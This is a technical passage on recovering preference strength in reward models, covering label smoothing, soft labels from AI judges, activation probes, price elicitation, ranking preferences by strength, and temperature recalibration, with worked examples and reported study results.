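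Tuning a single $\beta$ wouldn't hide distorted spacing or unequal scales between prompts, but the $R^2$ could. It measures how closely the ten points follow a curve with free height and slope, so a policy that lost a fifth of its possible gain at every data-set size would fit just as well. A developer whose labels come from an AI judge has no gold reward for finding the peak. To measure how much the missing preference strength hurts the policy in that situation, researchers would have to choose $\beta$ before looking at the gold reward, then compare the policy with one built from the gold scores at the same KL distance.

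## Ways to recover preference strength

In the earlier examples, one labeller values answers A, B and C at 10, 9.9 and 0, and another values them at 10, 0.1 and 0. Without noise, both labellers give the same verdicts, so any technique that uses only the hard labels must return the same scores for both. Such a technique can limit the reward gaps, but it can't recover preference strength. Distinguishing the two labellers requires more evidence, either from the judge or from people.

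### Techniques that only limit the gaps

Label smoothing replaces every hard label with the same soft one, such as 90% for the winner and 10% for the loser. For a single pair, the loss is then lowest when the gap $\Delta$ satisfies $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.9$, which gives $\Delta = \log 9$, or about 2.20, so longer training no longer pushes the gap towards infinity.

With three answers ranked A over B over C, smoothing asks for a gap of 2.20 on all three pairs. No scores can satisfy this, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. If each pair appears once, the best fit puts B halfway between A and C, and the gap $d$ between neighbours satisfies

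$$\sigma(d) + \sigma(2d) = 1.8, \qquad d \approx 1.63.$$

The model then predicts that A beats B 84% of the time and beats C 96% of the time. The scores are the same for both test labellers. Smoothing at 5% would widen the neighbouring gaps to 2.31 for both.

With enough data, flipping 10% of the labels at random has the same effect, because the higher-ranked answer in each pair then wins 90% of the comparisons, whatever the difference in utility.

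A margin changes the loss to $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$, which penalises a reward gap $\Delta$ smaller than $m$ more heavily. This loss still falls as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best when the labels never conflict. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) has a finite target gap, but it is the same for every pair. If every pair among three ranked answers has a target gap of $m$, the best gap between neighbouring answers is $2m/3$ for both labellers. Margins add information only if developers vary them between pairs using other evidence, such as annotators' statements that one answer is "much better".

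Developers can also penalise large reward gaps directly by adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$ to the loss. For a single pair, the gap that minimises the loss is then 1.6 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 3.4 with $\lambda = 0.01$. As with weight decay and early stopping, the scale of the gaps depends on the setting developers choose. Finite gaps are still useful because they let the KL coefficient limit how far the policy moves.

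### The judge's own probabilities

Soft labels can differ from pair to pair, so they may contain information that smoothing can't supply. Kim and colleagues list three ways to get them from an AI judge: repeat the query and average the verdicts, ask the judge to state a number, or read the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the two responses. If the judge gives A a probability $q$, the best gap for that pair is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 0.20 when $q$ is 55% and 4.60 when $q$ is 99%.

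An early example is *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Anthropic replaced human judgments of harmfulness with those of a language model. The researchers generated 182,831 comparisons and asked the model which response was less harmful, according to one of 16 written principles drawn at random. They used its probabilities for the two options as soft labels. These gave much better results than hard labels, and the researchers attribute this to the probabilities being fairly well calibrated.

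The probabilities were less useful when the judge reasoned first, because they were then usually close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore clamped them to between 40% and 60%. A looser clamp of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and the tighter one helped more. Without a clamp, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. *Constitutional AI* describes these improvements as qualitative and gives no figures for them.

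When nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, the tighter clamp amounts to label smoothing at 40%. It sets the target gap to 0.41 on almost every pair, so it discards any information the judge's confidence might have carried. Smaller gaps also make the policy move less under a fixed KL coefficient, which may explain the milder responses.

The main objection to soft labels is that a judge's probability may express its doubt about which answer is better, rather than how much better it is. Suppose a judge compares two doses of a medicine, one right and one dangerous, and also compares two limericks that differ slightly in rhythm:

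| Pair | Judge's probability for A | Utility at stake | Expected advantage of A | Gap from the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | 60% | 100 | 20 | 0.41 |
| Limericks | 99% | 1 | 0.98 | 4.60 |

Suppose a judge is 60% confident about which of two doses is right and 99% confident about which of two limericks is better. Soft labels based on these probabilities give the limericks a reward gap 11 times as large, even though choosing the right dose matters far more. The labels could be perfectly calibrated and still have this problem, since the judge may be right about 60% of such doses and 99% of such limericks. The expected advantage of A over B is the chance that A is better minus the chance that B is better, multiplied by the utility at stake, which the labels don't measure.

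Whitfill and Slocum make a similar objection to inferring strength from people's choices. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. Both win rates are close to 100%, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

Doubt is the right thing to measure when every correct answer is worth 1 and every wrong answer 0, because a response's expected utility is then its probability of being correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor, of FuturixAI, used their own model's calibrated estimate of this probability as a reward for training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained with the answer key. A random reward raised it by only 0.65 points. This result doesn't carry over to choices with unequal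 stakes, such as the doses and the limericks.

### Hard and soft labels from the same judges

A judge's doubt might still correlate with the strength of people's preferences well enough for soft labels to help. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, tested this by fitting Bradley–Terry models to the same judgments in hard and soft form. They aimed to reproduce the Elo ratings of 55 language models on Chatbot Arena, which are based on human votes. Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale, where a 100-point lead means a win rate of 64%.

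Eight open models acted as judges, each on about 25,000 pairs of responses. A judge scored both responses from 1 to 10 on six criteria, including factuality and clarity. Kargi and Salinas averaged the differences over the criteria and over both orders of presentation to get a single score difference, $s$. The hard labels recorded only a win, a loss or a tie. The soft labels were

$$q = \sigma(k s),$$

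where the factor $k$ converts the judge's points into log-odds. They fitted $k$ to human votes, leaving out every vote on the language model whose rating they were about to estimate. The table shows the average error in the ratings for four of the judges and for all eight together.

| Judge | Fitted $k$ | Error with hard labels | Error with soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.36 | 63.4 Elo | 17.1 Elo |
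| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.60 | 46.0 Elo | 13.6 Elo |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.41 | 43.9 Elo | 24.5 Elo |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 27.5 Elo | 16.7 Elo |
| Average of all eight | | 45.9 Elo | 17.9 Elo |

For two evenly matched models, an error of 45.9 points in the difference between their ratings changes the predicted win rate by about 6.6 percentage points, and an error of 17.9 points changes it by 2.6. The order of the models barely changed; each judge's rank correlation with the human ratings moved by 0.012 or less. The hard labels had mainly stretched the scale, putting strong models too high and weak ones too low.

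The judges' score differences contained information that the hard labels discarded. On pairs where both the judge and the human voter picked a winner, they agreed 53% of the time when $s$ was close to zero and 85% of the time when $|s|$ was above 4.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that information, because only the soft labels used a scale fitted to human votes. A fairer comparison would shrink all the hard-label ratings by one factor fitted to the same votes. This might remove many of the hard-label errors, since they grew steadily with a model's strength.

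The study also rates language models rather than individual responses. If one model beats another on 60% of prompts, even a deterministic judge picks the other model on the rest, and a Bradley–Terry fit can use these reversals to estimate the gap between the models. There are no reversals between two individual responses, because a deterministic judge always picks the same one. Ratings for models could therefore be accurate despite large errors in the gaps between responses, because those errors average out over hundreds of prompts.

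### Judges trained on the spread of votes

Developers can train a judge to predict how people's votes would split, instead of converting an existing judge's scores. Li and colleagues tried two methods. The first taught the judge to state the share of votes for each response, using 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. The second used reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one vote each.

The second method works because of how it rewards the judge. If the judge states a probability $p$ and the vote $y$ is 0 or 1, the reward is $1 - (p-y)^2$. When a share $q$ of voters would choose 1, the expected reward is

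$$1 - q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = q$. The judge never sees the share for any pair, but it does best by learning the typical share for pairs of that kind. If the votes come from a fixed rule, $q$ is 0 or 1 and the same training teaches the judge to be certain.

Li and colleagues tested the judges on about 1,000 new prompts. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted shares and how often each judge's choice matched the majority's.

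| Method | Gemma-2-9B, error | Gemma-2-9B, agreement | Qwen-2.5-7B, error | Qwen-2.5-7B, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 81% | 0.178 | 74% |
| Token probabilities, one fitted temperature | 0.084 | 81% | 0.117 | 74% |
| Trained on ten votes per prompt | 0.097 | 83% | 0.114 | 83% |
| Trained on one vote per prompt | 0.076 | 87% | 0.089 | 86% |

For the same total number of votes, adding prompts helped more than adding votes per prompt. Even the best predictions had a typical error of almost 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash again simulated the votes, so the results show only that a judge can learn a simulated population's disagreements. Li and colleagues also used a set with three human annotators per pair to test whether the judges picked the majority's winner, but not whether they predicted the split. The Gemma judge trained on single votes matched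 the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4.

Even a perfect prediction of how people split would measure preference strength only if their disagreement reflected it, and in the Pell Grant example it did not. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) combines vote shares with coarse quality ratings of single responses, from people or from strong language models. Ratings can help when a model learns both a score and a spread, because vote shares alone don't determine the scale, and doubling every score and spread leaves the shares unchanged.

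### Signals inside the judge

A judge's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute, may contain information that its verdict doesn't reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this by fitting probes, small classifiers that predict human preferences from these activations. On LLMBar, the probes matched the human labels 84.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the judges' order-averaged verdicts. Much of the probes' accuracy came from length, since always choosing the shorter answer scores about 80%. With the influence of length and eight other surface features removed, the probes still scored 68.6%.

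The probes' advantage over the verdicts was much smaller or reversed where length didn't mislead the judges. On JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers, the probes scored 54.8% and the verdicts 54.5%. On a set of human preferences published by Anthropic, the probes scored 55.5% and the verdicts 58.2%.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports a similar difference between activations and outputs in small models, using 500 labelled pairs. Asking a model to label the pairs worked poorly, even with an optimised prompt. A linear probe on its activations also outperformed a fine-tuned classifier in two of three settings.

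Both studies use probes to decide which response wins, so they can correct an AI judge's ranking but do not recover how much better one response is than another. A probe fitted to winners captures how predictable people's choices are from the activations, so its scores again mix uncertainty about which response is preferred with strength of preference. To look for strength inside a judge, researchers would need to fit the probe to ratings of how much better one response is.

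### Ratings and prices

People can state preference strength directly. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. The labellers said that naming a price made each judgment take roughly 6% to 10% longer. If $w$ is the price for replacing $y$ with $y'$, the reward model minimises

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2.$$

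The best reward gap is now the price, so it is finite and varies from pair to pair. Prices also put preferences about arithmetic and poetry on one scale. The method assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a labeller, and it divides each labeller's prices by their standard deviation to make labellers comparable. Nobody actually paid, so the prices may not match what people would give up.

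Whitfill and Slocum tested a deterministic labeller, a gold reward model that scored pairs of responses. They trained one policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on hard labels, which record only which response scored higher, and another with a squared-error version of DPO on the exact score gaps. The second policy's mean gold reward was 50% higher. It did better after 2,000 training steps than the first did after 14,000, and its advantage was largest on pairs with wide score gaps. Part of the difference may come from the KL coefficient, which has different effects in the two losses, but the result suggests that training without preference strength can produce a worse policy.

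With real prices, the benefits were smaller and uneven:

| Measure | Hard labels | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, on differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, on differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The policy trained on prices improved in substance and got worse in style, as expected if labellers pay little for style. In a separate experiment, labellers chose between two simple models that differed on only three prompts. Training on prices favoured the labeller's choice in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on hard labels.

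Two of their other arguments are weaker. The first is that a model fitted to prices predicts held-out prices with 56% less squared error than one fitted to hard labels. But the hard-label model has its own unit, and the difference in units alone adds to its error unless its outputs are rescaled first. The second argument, against the Bradley–Terry model, is that the prices don't follow a logistic distribution. But that model assumes logistic noise in judgments of a given pair, and makes no assumption about how preference strengths vary across pairs.

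Ratings on a short scale are easier to collect but contain less information, because the step from "bad" to "normal" need not equal the step from "normal" to "good". *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses distributions over ratings on a bounded scale. This keeps scores finite, but hard labels still push the winner towards the top rating and the loser towards the bottom. Labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" confine each response to part of the scale. Adding them changed overall benchmark scores by between −0.3 and +1.0 points, but those benchmarks measure accuracy, so they wouldn't show an improvement in the spacing between scores.

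### Comparing one preference with another

People who can't quantify a preference may still be able to say which of two preferences is stronger. *ResponseRank*, the method Kaufmann and colleagues tested in simulation, learns from such comparisons. It ranks pairs of responses by a signal of preference strength, such as how quickly an annotator answered, and trains the reward gaps to follow the same order. It ranks pairs only within groups, such as those judged by one annotator, so that a slow reader's preferences aren't mistaken for weak ones. Within a group, the method assumes only that a stronger signal means a stronger preference.

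For a group with pairs in decreasing order of strength and reward gaps $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$, the method maximises

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\Delta_i}}{1 + \sum_{j \ge i} e^{\Delta_j}}.$$

The 1 stands for an imaginary pair that has a gap of zero and always comes last, which keeps the other gaps positive. With one pair per group, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability.

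Kaufmann and colleagues tried three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a data set with 227 crowdworkers and four annotations per comparison. Using agreement between annotators raised the *RewardBench 2* score by 3 points over the standard fit, and matched the standard fit's score with about 30% fewer pairs. Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times did poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair. In simulated control tasks, where the true returns supplied the signal, the resulting policies generally improved, but often by less than the margin of error.

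The idea could also work for an AI judge with no noise. The question "Is A a bigger improvement over B than B is over C?" separates the two test labellers. The first would say no, because it puts A 0.1 above B and B 9.9 above C, and the second would say yes. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that, under reasonable assumptions, the order of such differences determines utility up to a linear transformation. The answers would still not fix the overall scale, and if they never conflict, the formula above again rewards ever larger gaps. It is also unclear whether an AI judge would answer consistently, since *ResponseRank*'s tests on language data used signals from people.

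Lotteries can compare the strength of preferences across prompts. Suppose a labeller must choose between a model that always fixes a limerick and one that fixes a dangerous dose with probability $p$ and is otherwise unchanged. If the labeller is indifferent at $p = 0.01$, fixing the dose is worth 100 times as much as fixing the limerick. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if preferences over whole models, including such mixtures, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, they determine the rewards up to one scale shared by all prompts and a constant for each prompt. They leave collecting such choices to future work.

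### Recalibrating on human votes

A small set of human votes can correct the scale of a reward model that developers have already trained. Temperature scaling divides every gap by one number $T$ and predicts

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta/T),$$

with $T$ chosen to minimise the log loss on the votes. This takes little data. If every fitted gap is 5 and people choose the favoured response 77% of the time, the best $T$ is about 4.1, and 200 votes determine it with a standard error of about 14%.

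The same approach works for a panel of judges. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, weights each judge's votes by its accuracy on a labelled sample, then fits a curve that turns the weighted total into a probability. Li tested panels of 38 to 174 judges on four benchmarks and recommends keeping weak judges. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, since the weighting can reverse its votes. In theory, adding a judge cannot raise the loss of an ideally calibrated prediction.

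The reported improvements are questionable. On JudgeBench, the full panel picked the right answer 73.9% of the time before calibration and had a log loss of 0.016 afterwards. Each wrong pick has a log loss of at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so an average of 0.016 requires an accuracy of nearly 98%. One possible cause is that the data list the correct answer first, so the fitted curve could learn to favour that position regardless of the judges' votes. The votes in this study also predict which answer is correct, so even reliable figures would measure uncertainty about correctness rather than preference strength.

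Temperature scaling has a more basic limit, because dividing every gap by the same positive number can't change their order or relative sizes. Suppose a reward model fitted to noiseless labels puts A 5 above B and B 5 above C, while people are nearly indifferent between A and B. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best temperature gives:

| Pair | People | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
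|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 52% | 99.3% | 77% |
| B over C | 95% | 99.3% | 77% |
| A over C | 95% | 99.995% | 92% |

The predictions improve on average, but the model still scores A's advantage over B as equal to B's advantage over C. If the model had ranked B above A, changing the temperature could not have corrected that either.

Using a separate temperature for each kind of prompt can correct a reward scale that differs between them. In the earlier example, the fitted gap was 1 for two sums and 3 for two poems, while the true differences were 4 and 0.5. Dividing by temperatures of 0.25 for sums and 6 for poems would restore the true differences, but developers would then need human votes for each kind of prompt. To correct the spacing of answers to a single prompt, they need evidence about those answers or similar ones.
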